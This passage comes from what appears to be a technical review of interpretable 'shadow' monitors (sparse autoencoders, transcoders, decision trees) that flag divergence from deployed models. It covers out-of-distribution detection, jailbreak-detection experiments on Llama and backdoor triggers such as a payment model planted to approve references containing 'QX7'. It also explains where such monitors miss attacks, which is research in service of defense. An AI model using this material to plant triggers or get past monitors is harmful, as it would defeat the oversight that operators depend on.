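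For the second task, four-layer models learned to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention component at a time with SVD. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified model. Disagreements were more common in the new languages than in Java. Agreement fell most on words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying a single component cut it to 75% on these words in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. Agreement did not noticeably fall on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

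Divergence often rose on unfamiliar inputs, which supports one part of the proposal, but many of the alarms would have been false. The original was nearly perfect on new bracket patterns, so almost every disagreement was the shadow's error, and an operator who switched to the shadow's answer would have made the system worse. With one-hot attention on deeply nested brackets, the shadow was right more often than the original when they disagreed. An operator who saw only the divergence scores could not have told these two cases apart.

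The evidence is indirect because each simplified model changed a small part of the original and reused the rest. None was an SAE or a transcoder. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger differences.

### High average fidelity doesn't clear the shadow

A shadow's high fidelity is some evidence that it is right about a pattern across many similar prompts, but much weaker evidence that it is right about a single unusual input that has been flagged. Mao and colleagues reason from fidelity in a similar way about their replacement models. One type of circuit was missing from their smallest model, and they used the 98.7% match in outputs to rule out a poor replacement model as the cause.

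Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that an average can understate a shadow's error near the input it was built around. He trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points on a plane and chose 50 locations where it was almost undecided. Around each one, he fitted a logistic model, a simple readable formula that outputs a probability, to the network's answers at 3,000 nearby points. On fresh points, the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 overall but 0.1094 close to the chosen location. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the average. At the chosen locations, the probabilities differed by about 0.19 on average. Inputs where the network is almost undecided are hard for a simple formula to match, and a small error in the shadow's probability there can change which class it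 predicts.

Reconstruction scores for SAEs can hide errors in a similar way. In many language models, one direction accounts for much of the variation in a layer's activations, and SAEs reconstruct it almost exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the error on everything else is larger than the reported error by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variation. If that share is 80%, the error is about five times the reported value.

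Formal guarantees have the same limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a bound on a language model's average loss (how badly it predicts text) by way of an SAE:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the model's average loss, and $R(h_G)$ is its average loss when SAE reconstructions replace one layer's activations, using only features that appeared in a calibration set. $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average change in loss caused by the SAE, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need other features, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The bound covers averages over inputs from the same source as the test data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single unusual payment. However, an operator can check whether a flagged input activates features that never appeared in calibration. If it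 does, nobody has tested the SAE on inputs like that one, and SAE error becomes a more likely explanation for the disagreement.

### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can also agree on ordinary inputs while relying on different evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, it computed the log-odds, $\ell = \ln(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no}))$, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, $\Delta\ell$. If removing a sentence cuts the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0, so that sentence's attribution is 2.20.

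For a surrogate $S$ and a target model $T$, the two measures of agreement are:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T)$$

Prediction fidelity, $F_{\text{pred}}$, measures how well one model's answers predict the other's. Attribution fidelity, $F_{\text{attr}}$, measures how well the effects of removing text on one model predict the effects on the other. Both run from 0 to 1. The median prediction fidelity across pairs of models was 0.718, while attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity was 0.168.

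The gap between the two measures is partly an artefact. Capable models mostly answer yes-or-no questions correctly, which raises prediction fidelity even if their finer judgements differ. The two figures were 0.498 and 0.428 when the correct answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 when it was "no". Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was clearly higher than prediction fidelity, but it was still only about 0.5, so the models often disagreed about which sentences mattered.

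Such differences can trigger an alarm even when the deployed model is behaving normally. Suppose the deployed model answers "yes" because of a passage's second sentence, and the shadow answers "yes" because of the fifth. They will agree as long as both sentences support the same answer, but may disagree on a passage that lacks the fifth. None of the 11 models was trained to imitate another, so a shadow trained to imitate the deployed model might rely on more of the same evidence.

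Training for imitation doesn't guarantee that, though. The Copenhagen example suggested that a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps the original model takes, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* confirms this in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a shortcut may fail on unfamiliar data.

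One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the original layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the second kind of match in Google's transcoders for Gemma 3. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a small set of the layer's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Several shadows can fit equally well

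*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper treats every explanation of an AI model as a surrogate, chosen from a set of candidates to answer certain questions about the model. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate answers those questions best. The paper argues that explanations are not identifiable for the most common interpretability tasks, because several incompatible ones fit equally well.

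Its worked example is a tiny network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A surrogate that keeps only $A$, only $B$, or both always gives the right output on ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest surrogate doesn't determine whether to keep $A$ or $B$, because the two are interchangeable.

Suppose these surrogates serve as shadows, and each reads the network's own values for the parts it keeps. An anomaly then forces one part to 1 while the input is 0.

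| Situation | Deployed network | Shadow with $A$ only | Shadow with $B$ only | Shadow with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, $X=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, $X=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, anomaly in $A$ | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| $X=0$, anomaly in $B$ | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

The bold entries are the only disagreements. All three shadows have perfect fidelity on normal inputs, but whether a given anomaly raises an alarm depends on which shadow the operator happened to choose. The shadow with both parts is a perfect copy of the model, so it never raises an alarm.

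The explanation that comes with an alarm is also ambiguous, partly because transcoder features depend on random starting values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also proves that two SAEs can have the same set of features and meet the same limit on reconstruction error, yet activate different features on the same input. Burger found a similar ambiguity in linear surrogates of a model trained on census records. A surrogate's most important feature changed for 8% of the 250 people he tested when he redrew the sample used to fit it, and for 16% to 20% when he shuffled features within the sample. The surrogates' average error barely changed, so their fidelity would not be a reason to prefer either explanation.

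### Checks that could separate the two causes

Researchers have tried parts of several checks, though mostly to study models or explanations rather than to investigate alarms.

An operator could train several shadows independently and compare their answers on the flagged input. If three shadows give payment B approval probabilities of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.12, against the deployed model's 0.90, the deployed model looks more likely to be at fault. If they give 0.15, 0.85 and 0.50, the first shadow's answer is weak evidence of an anomaly. But shadows of the same type, trained on the same data, can fail on the same inputs. In the bracket experiment, SVD and clustering both failed on new patterns, so an operator comparing only those two might have wrongly blamed the original. One-hot attention, which didn't depend on the training data, stayed close to the original, which would have suggested that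 the other two shadows were at fault. Shadows built in different ways should therefore be more informative than copies with different random starting values. Burger's repeated refits are similar to this check, but he used them to see how explanations change, not to decide which model was at fault.

The most direct test is to compare both models' outputs with the correct answer, where one exists. The bank will eventually learn whether some payments were fraudulent, and a programmer can run code that a model writes. Friedman and colleagues used this test on the bracket task. If the deployed model was right and the shadow wrong, the alarm probably came from the shadow's error, although an abnormal process can still produce a right answer. If the bank learns about a fraud a month later, it can use the case to improve the shadow but can no longer stop the payment.

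A third check is to change the input or feature that the shadow identifies as the cause. With a tree, the operator can remove the odd string from payment B and run the deployed model again. If the probability of approval falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the string affected the decision. With an SAE or a transcoder, the operator can instead switch off a feature inside the deployed model, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they traced how their model completes an acronym. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a traced circuit is first of all an explanation of the replacement model. The operator therefore needs to measure the effect on the deployed model's own output.

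Interventions can mislead too. In the network with two copies of the input, switching off $A$ changes nothing when $X$ is 1, because $B$ is enough by itself, so an operator could wrongly conclude that $A$ played no part. An intervention that changes the answer identifies a cause, but a person still has to judge whether that cause was legitimate. For example, a foreign charity's reference format might be a good reason to approve a payment.

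The operator can also refit the shadow on the new kind of input and see whether the gap closes. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, provide the mathematics for SAEs and transcoders. They treat the shadow as covering a limited number of directions in the space of activations, and split its loss on new inputs into two parts:

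$$\mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{shadow}}) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{shadow}})-\mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{due to the shadow}}$$

$\Pi_{\text{shadow}}$ stands for the directions that the shadow covers, and $\Pi_{\text{best}}$ for the best choice of the same number of directions for the new inputs. Suppose the new activations are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the shadow can cover only one direction, which is the first coordinate. It misses the second coordinate, so its squared error is 4 on each input. Covering the second coordinate instead would reduce the error to 1, so 3 of the 4 units of error are due to the shadow.

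Lim and colleagues adjusted existing shadows using about 2,048 activations from the new inputs, which took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small. The figures below show how much the model's prediction loss changed when a transcoder's output replaced the real activations.

| New inputs | GPT-2 Small, before and after | Pythia-1.4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Web text from after the model's training | 0.0281 → 0.0167 | 0.0278 → 0.0269 |
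| Financial filings | 0.0201 → 0.0009 | 0.0300 → 0.0230 |
| Prompts meant to induce false answers | 0.0473 → 0.0014 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 |

For GPT-2, the adjustment removed over 95% of the change on two of the three kinds of input, so most of that gap came from the shadow. For Pythia, most of the change remained, but that doesn't show that Pythia was behaving oddly. The adjustment affected only how the transcoder turns features back into activations, and a shadow with different features might have closed more of the gap.

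To judge whether such a change is real, an operator needs to know how much the measurement varies by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares a circuit found on one dataset with a circuit found directly on another, using the same test examples, and allows for the variation expected from drawing a different test set.

Refitting the shadow works better for a batch of similar alarms, such as those from the first week of payments in a new currency, than for a single strange payment. Like the original training, refitting needs clean data. If the new batch contains backdoor triggers, the gap may close even though the deployed model was at fault.

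An operator could instead estimate how large the shadow's error should be on each input. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear formula applied to a model's activations explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of an SAE's errors. The monitor could then flag only errors much larger than the formula predicts. But an anomaly also changes the activations, so the formula might predict a large error and the monitor would treat the error as normal.

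## Does divergence reveal inputs unlike the training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are the easiest anomalies to test a monitor on, because researchers can make them by corrupting ordinary text or taking images from another dataset. Suresh and colleagues ran the closest test of the proposal so far, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the shadow.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues call their measure, the scaled reconstruction error plus a penalty for rarely active features, the energy score.

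Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a routine question and a garbled one. The SAE's median error on its training data is 0.5, and its three features are active on 50%, 20% and 1% of the training examples. A feature active on a share $p$ of those examples has weight $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, so the weights are 0, 1.39 and 4.60.

| | Routine question | Garbled question |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
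| Feature strengths | 2.0, 1.0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 1.5 |
| Error term | 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.20 |
| Feature term | 1.0 × 1.39 = 1.39 | 1.5 × 4.60 = 6.90 |
| Energy score | 2.19 | 8.10 |

The garbled question scores 5.91 points higher, but only 0.40 of that comes from the reconstruction error. The rest comes from one rare feature, which is a sign of an unusual input but isn't a gap between the deployed model and its shadow. A high energy score can therefore occur with very little internal divergence.

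### Typos and Shakespeare

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to identify for a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no typos, so any typo is new to the model. The researchers then chose a share of the words and put one typo in each, for example by swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key.

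When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more SAE features were active at layer 6 than on clean text. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. The table below shows how well a threshold on the score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 80% of their words.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the normal average) | Clean stories wrongly flagged | Stories with typos caught |
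|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

These results are very good, but typos in 80% of words are an extreme change. With typos in 20% of words, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.815. The score still did better than two standard alternatives at that level. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from the normal average while adjusting for how much they normally vary in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.762. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is, had an AUROC of 0.573.

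On the lighter typos, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). They may flag different stories. If so, an operator could catch more by using both.

The energy score also seems to depend little on the SAE's random starting values. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more SAEs and found almost the same distribution of scores each time. The features do depend on the starting values, so the explanation for an alarm can vary between SAEs even if the alarm itself is stable.

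### A larger model

Llama 3.1 8B's training data probably contains many typos. On TinyStories, the model's average energy score rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, and the scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped more than they did for the small model.

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Typos in 5% of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with more typos. On a version of the test that excludes questions likely to be in training data, accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words, so memorised questions may explain part of the fall on the original test.

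This links unfamiliar input to worse answers only on average, so an operator can't tell from it whether the questions with the highest scores were the ones Llama got wrong. The 5% figure is also a problem for a monitor. Even in the small model, which had never seen a typo, detection was far from perfect when 20% of words had one, so lighter corruption could do real damage without raising an alarm.

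### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues tried 9,938 of them on Llama, and 46% succeeded. They picked the 100 SAE features that correlated most strongly with success. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. Some gap was bound to appear, because the researchers had selected the features for their correlation with success.

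They also trained a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. Using only the number of extra active features, it flagged 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 32.0% of the failed ones. This is better than chance but far weaker than the typo results.

The test also provides little evidence about divergence, because the classifier didn't use reconstruction error. Both groups consisted of jailbreak attempts, so the 32.0% isn't a false-positive rate for ordinary prompts. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that uses only the prompt, flagged 48.3% of the adversarial prompts. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the two had different tasks and weren't compared at the same false-positive rate.

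Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama so that the features on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09 percentage points. They think this supports the view that jailbreaks work by pushing the model into unfamiliar territory. But failed jailbreaks are prompts that Llama refused, so the fine-tuning may simply have taught it to treat more prompts like the ones it refuses.

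A second fine-tuning experiment, which moved the features of passages with speech-recognition errors towards those of the clean versions, leaves the same doubt. The share of questions that Llama answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the faulty passages, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones, so most of the gain can't have come from correcting a reaction to unfamiliar text.

### Comparing images with a class average

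For image classifiers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces a detector called SAID. Its tests use classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a vision transformer, SAID has an SAE at each of four layers. For each class and layer, it stores the average SAE features of the training images. When a new image arrives, it compares the image's features $z_l$ with the average $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ for the class that the classifier predicts:

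$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, and $L$ is the set of layers. Suppose the average features for "cat" at one layer are (4, 3, 0). An image with features (8, 6, 0) has a similarity of 1, because the pattern is the same and only the strength differs. An image with features (0, 3, 4) has a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. SAID flags an image when the average similarity over all layers is too low.

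SAID measures distance from normal features rather than a gap between two models. It discards the SAE's decoder after training, so it never computes a reconstruction error. Its results are relevant to whether SAE features help with OOD detection, but SAID doesn't test divergence.

The main tests use what the paper calls semantic shift, which in these benchmarks means images of things outside the 1,000 classes. A detector could detect this shift because the inputs themselves change, unlike when the same payment acquires a different correct label. The table shows averages over eight image collections, with AUROC multiplied by 100. The missed share is the percentage of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Papers call this FPR95, short for false positive rate, although it counts missed detections.

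| | SAID | Best of seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, AUROC | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| Vision transformer, OOD images missed | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 (an older design), AUROC | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50, OOD images missed | 30.5% | 29.3% |

SAID has a clear lead on the vision transformer and practically none on ResNet-50. The averages also combine very different results. On the vision transformer, SAID missed 3.5% of images of handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and 83.8% of images in SSB-Hard, a collection of new classes that resemble the familiar ones.

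Part of SAID's advantage seems to come from using earlier layers as well as the final one, which improved its AUROC on every collection. Adding earlier layers also helped a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares an image with stored training examples, whether that detector used SAE features or raw activations. The nearest-neighbour detector gained more than SAID did, but SAID still scored higher overall. SAID also needs less storage because it keeps one average per class and layer instead of a large set of examples.

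The best layer depended on the kind of shift. Unusual textures and blurred or noisy photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while new classes similar to the old ones were easiest to detect in the last layer. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can't pick the best layer in advance, so SAID's simple average over layers was a reasonable compromise.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) report less encouraging results for a similar method. They train one SAE on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise the whole image. Their score is the KL divergence between the image's features and the average features of its predicted class, so again there is no second model.

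They used five of SAID's eight collections, leaving out the digits, clothing and medical images, which are the easiest to tell from ImageNet. On the vision transformer, their AUROC was 87.3, slightly below the 87.6 of relative Mahalanobis distance, a refinement of ordinary Mahalanobis distance. But they missed 41.0% of OOD images, compared with 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis distance. On the Swin Transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance was better on both measures. SAID's lead is also smaller on these five collections, where its published vision transformer results average an AUROC of 88.9, against 87.5 for the best alternative.

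Oh and colleagues also looked at which features an OOD image activates inside the model. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant that the classifier labels "plant pot" activates the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly than a real plant pot does. It barely activates the features typical of unrelated classes. An unfamiliar image's activations can therefore resemble those of a weak example of a familiar class.

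### What the activations leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fully solve this problem. They trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and their activations overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing.

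Larger models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on activations from four ImageNet classifiers. They gave it an unfair advantage by including activations from OOD images as well as normal ones, but it still couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD collections from normal images. Some of the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar image never reaches the layer the detector uses.

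They also found that including activation directions irrelevant to a given set of OOD images lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points. But the most useful directions for detecting one set made detection worse on others. Tuning a score to known anomalies could therefore make it worse at detecting unknown ones.

The first problem applies to any internal score at the affected layer. If a dog and a cat produce the same activations, they also produce the same SAE features, reconstruction error and energy score. A shadow that reads the raw input, such as a weight-sparse transformer, could respond differently to the dog. But it is trained to imitate a model that classifies both animals as cats, so there is no particular reason to expect a different response.

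### Disagreement over a batch

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that checks, without using the correct answers, whether a classifier has become less accurate since launch. D3M compares answers over a batch of inputs, while the methods described so far assess one input at a time using the model's internals.

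D3M first trains the classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single set. This allows it to draw many alternative sets of answers. The deployed model's own answer $\bar y_i$ to input $i$ is the one with the highest average probability. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the disagreement rate of alternative $k$ is the share of its answers $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ that differ from the deployed model's:

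$$\text{DisRate}(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\}, \qquad \phi = \max_k \text{DisRate}(k)$$

The score $\phi$ is the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the deployed model. If three alternatives differ from it on 4, 6 and 9 patients in a batch of 50, $\phi$ is 9/50, or 0.18. The experiments used 5,000 alternatives.

Next, D3M calibrates the score by computing $\phi$ for each of 1,000 batches drawn from held-out normal data. After launch, it computes $\phi$ for a new batch in the same way and raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the calibration scores. If 90% of the normal batches scored below 0.22, the batch with 0.18 would pass.

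D3M still lacks an interpretable shadow. Its alternative models share every layer but the last with the deployed model and are no easier to interpret. They would also share its inability to tell dogs from cats. The sampled last layers mostly agreed with the deployed model, so Nguyen and colleagues draw each answer at random from the predicted probabilities to add variety. The disagreement therefore partly reflects the deployed model's uncertainty rather than a conflict between two ways of solving the task.

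The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm in three cases where accuracy is known to fall: heart-disease records from hospitals outside the training data, CIFAR-10.1 (a set of small photographs collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 data as closely as possible), and tissue images from a new hospital.

| Batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
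| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These averages include only runs in which D3M wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of normal batches. Nguyen and colleagues repeated runs until they had ten such runs for each setting. Results on small batches varied widely between runs, which probably explains the dip for heart disease at a batch size of 20.

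On CIFAR-10.1 with batches of 50, a test based on relative Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm only 4% of the time, compared with 74% for D3M. Detectron, another disagreement method, reached 83%, but it needs the original training data and retrains a model during monitoring. Disagreement can apparently reveal a drop in accuracy even when the inputs look almost the same as before.

### Why a batch is easier to judge than one input

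Suppose a shadow disagrees with the deployed model on 10% of normal inputs and on 20% of some new kind of input. An alarm at every disagreement would wrongly flag 10% of the normal inputs and catch only 20% of the new ones. Batches of 200 inputs would average 20 disagreements if the inputs were normal and 40 if they were new, with standard deviations of about four and six. An alarm at 30 or more disagreements would wrongly flag about 2% of the normal batches and catch about 97% of the new ones.

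With $n$ inputs and disagreement rates $p$ and $q$, the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to $n$, but the variation due to chance grows only with its square root:

$$\frac{n(q-p)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = \sqrt n\,\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

In the example, the gap is a third of a standard deviation for one input and 4.7 standard deviations for the average of 200 inputs. Averaging probably also helped in the TinyStories test, where each story's score is an average over its characters.

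The calculation assumes the inputs are independent. If one customer sends 40 similar payments in a morning, a single quirk of the shadow could produce 40 disagreements. It also assumes the whole batch has changed. If one payment in 200 carries an attacker's trigger, the expected number of disagreements rises from 20 to at most 20.9, too small a rise to notice. Batch tests suit gradual changes, such as a new type of customer, but are little use against a rare attack. They also can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

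The theory behind D3M leads to a similar rule. Suppose other classifiers that are about as accurate as the deployed model on familiar data disagree with it more on the new data. If $\xi$ is the largest increase in disagreement and $\epsilon_f$ is the deployed model's error rate on familiar data, the batch size needed is roughly proportional to $1/(\xi-2\epsilon_f)^2$. With an error rate of 0.02, an increase of 0.14 would need a batch about four times as large as an increase of 0.24.

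The proof assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which the test has almost no power at any batch size, even if accuracy has fallen. This happens when the alternatives already disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar data as they ever do on new data. It is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

According to Nguyen and colleagues' project web page, D3M also doesn't yet work when a language model classifies inputs by following a prompt, because the method needs its own last layer.

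### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. In the TinyStories experiment, passages of Shakespeare averaged an energy score of 600.4, compared with 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words and 558.0 for modern poetry. An operator who set a blocking threshold low enough to catch the average story with typos would also block the average Shakespeare passage. In the bracket experiment by Friedman and colleagues, the simplified models often failed on new patterns that the original handled almost perfectly.

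D3M did better at ignoring harmless change in a test on hospital records from more than 200,000 patients. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on older records to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on each later half-year. The patient population changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. Tests based on statistical distance raised many alarms, while D3M raised few.

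They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance dropped, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew. This is some of the best evidence for comparing answers instead of measuring unfamiliarity, although D3M tests batches and its disagreement score isn't interpretable.

Harmful inputs can also resemble the training data. The one-class classifier missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks, and many jailbreaks are ordinary English prose, such as a request to play a private investigator who needs someone's home address. The Llama SAE was trained on a million real chatbot conversations. Some of them probably included similar attempts, so the SAE may have learned features for them.

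A fraudster could copy a bank customer's usual amounts, payees and times of day. Every detail of the fraudulent payment would then be common in the training data. The deployed model and the shadow would probably both approve it with similar probabilities, the reconstruction error would be small, and the divergence score would stay low.

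## Does divergence reveal a hidden trigger planted in the model?

Suppose an attacker has trained a bank's payment model to approve any payment with "QX7" in its reference field. The bank fits a decision tree to the model's answers on 100,000 past payments, none of which contains that string, so the tree can't learn that "QX7" leads to approval. When a fraudster adds the string to a payment that the model would normally refuse, the model approves it, but the tree should still refuse it. The monitor raises an alarm because the outputs differ.

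Detecting a hidden trigger looks easier than telling dogs from cats, where the classifier's activations overlapped and left a monitor little to detect. A backdoored model has to respond to its trigger for the attack to work, so the comparison can detect a large change in output as long as the shadow's answer stays the same. A tree that never checks the reference field will ignore "QX7", but a shadow that uses the field might react unpredictably because the string is new to it. If the trigger leaves the model's answer unchanged, the outputs won't differ, and the operator needs a method that examines how the model reached its answer, such as functional attribution.

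### How a shadow can inherit the backdoor

The shadow learns from the deployed model's outputs, so any payment in its training data that contains the trigger is labelled with the attacker's chosen answer. If 1,000 of the 100,000 payments contain "QX7" and the model approved them all, the tree can match the model better by adding a check for the string. A single such payment would hardly affect a small tree, though a larger shadow might memorise it. Reusing the deployed model's training data is especially risky, because if an attacker poisoned that data, it contains triggers.

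Clean data may not be enough to reveal a trigger if the shadow contains parts of the deployed model. A replacement model keeps the original's attention components, so if one of them detects the trigger and passes that information on, the replacement model may give the attacker's answer too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries the same risk because the deployed model's layers still produce the answer. A tree trained from scratch shares nothing with the deployed model except the answers it learned from.

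The published experiments below test the clean-shadow argument, but they compare only outputs, and none uses an interpretable stand-in.

### A game between attacker and defender

In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center put the problem in mathematical form. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about models that answer 0 or 1:

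1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original model $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees with at most 100 leaves.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must change the answer on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*), \qquad \mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

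4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can read the model and run it on random inputs, and must then accept or reject.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

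The theorems require the trigger to be chosen at random. Suppose every model in the class refuses exactly one payment and approves all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the model that refuses it, then switch to one that refuses some other random payment. With or without a backdoor, the defender would receive a model that refuses one random payment, along with an unrelated payment that it approves, so no defender could do better than guessing. Real attackers can choose their own triggers, so the theorems don't directly cover them.

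### Learning a copy and comparing

The defender's basic strategy, which resembles the shadow proposal, is to learn a copy of the model from its answers on random inputs, then compare the two on the suspect input. Since the backdoor changes very few answers, a modest sample will probably contain none of them, and the copy will behave like the model without the backdoor. A larger sample would make the copy more accurate but more likely to include a changed answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore limit the sample size, learn many copies from separate samples and take a majority vote.

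How well this works depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "refuse any payment above a limit" have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable limit gives one payment either label, but no limit refuses the smaller of two payments and approves the larger. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

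$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives the constants: voting wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and no strategy can guarantee more than $1-\frac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, except that guessing always achieves one half.

For a class with $d=10$ and a backdoor that changes at most one answer in 100,000, the proof uses a sample of 20,000 random inputs for each copy. The chance that a sample contains a changed answer is at most 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20%. A copy learned from a sample with no changed answers is wrong on a random input with probability at most 10/20,001, or about 0.05%.

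If the defender receives the original model, the average share of wrong votes is at most 0.05%, so the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. If the defender receives the backdoored model, the vote fails only if either altered samples or ordinary prediction errors spoil at least a quarter of the copies. Prediction errors do so with probability at most 0.2%, and altered samples with probability at most $e^{-r/200}$ for $r$ copies, or about 0.005% for 2,000. Averaged over the two cases, the defender's probability of winning is at least 99.85%.

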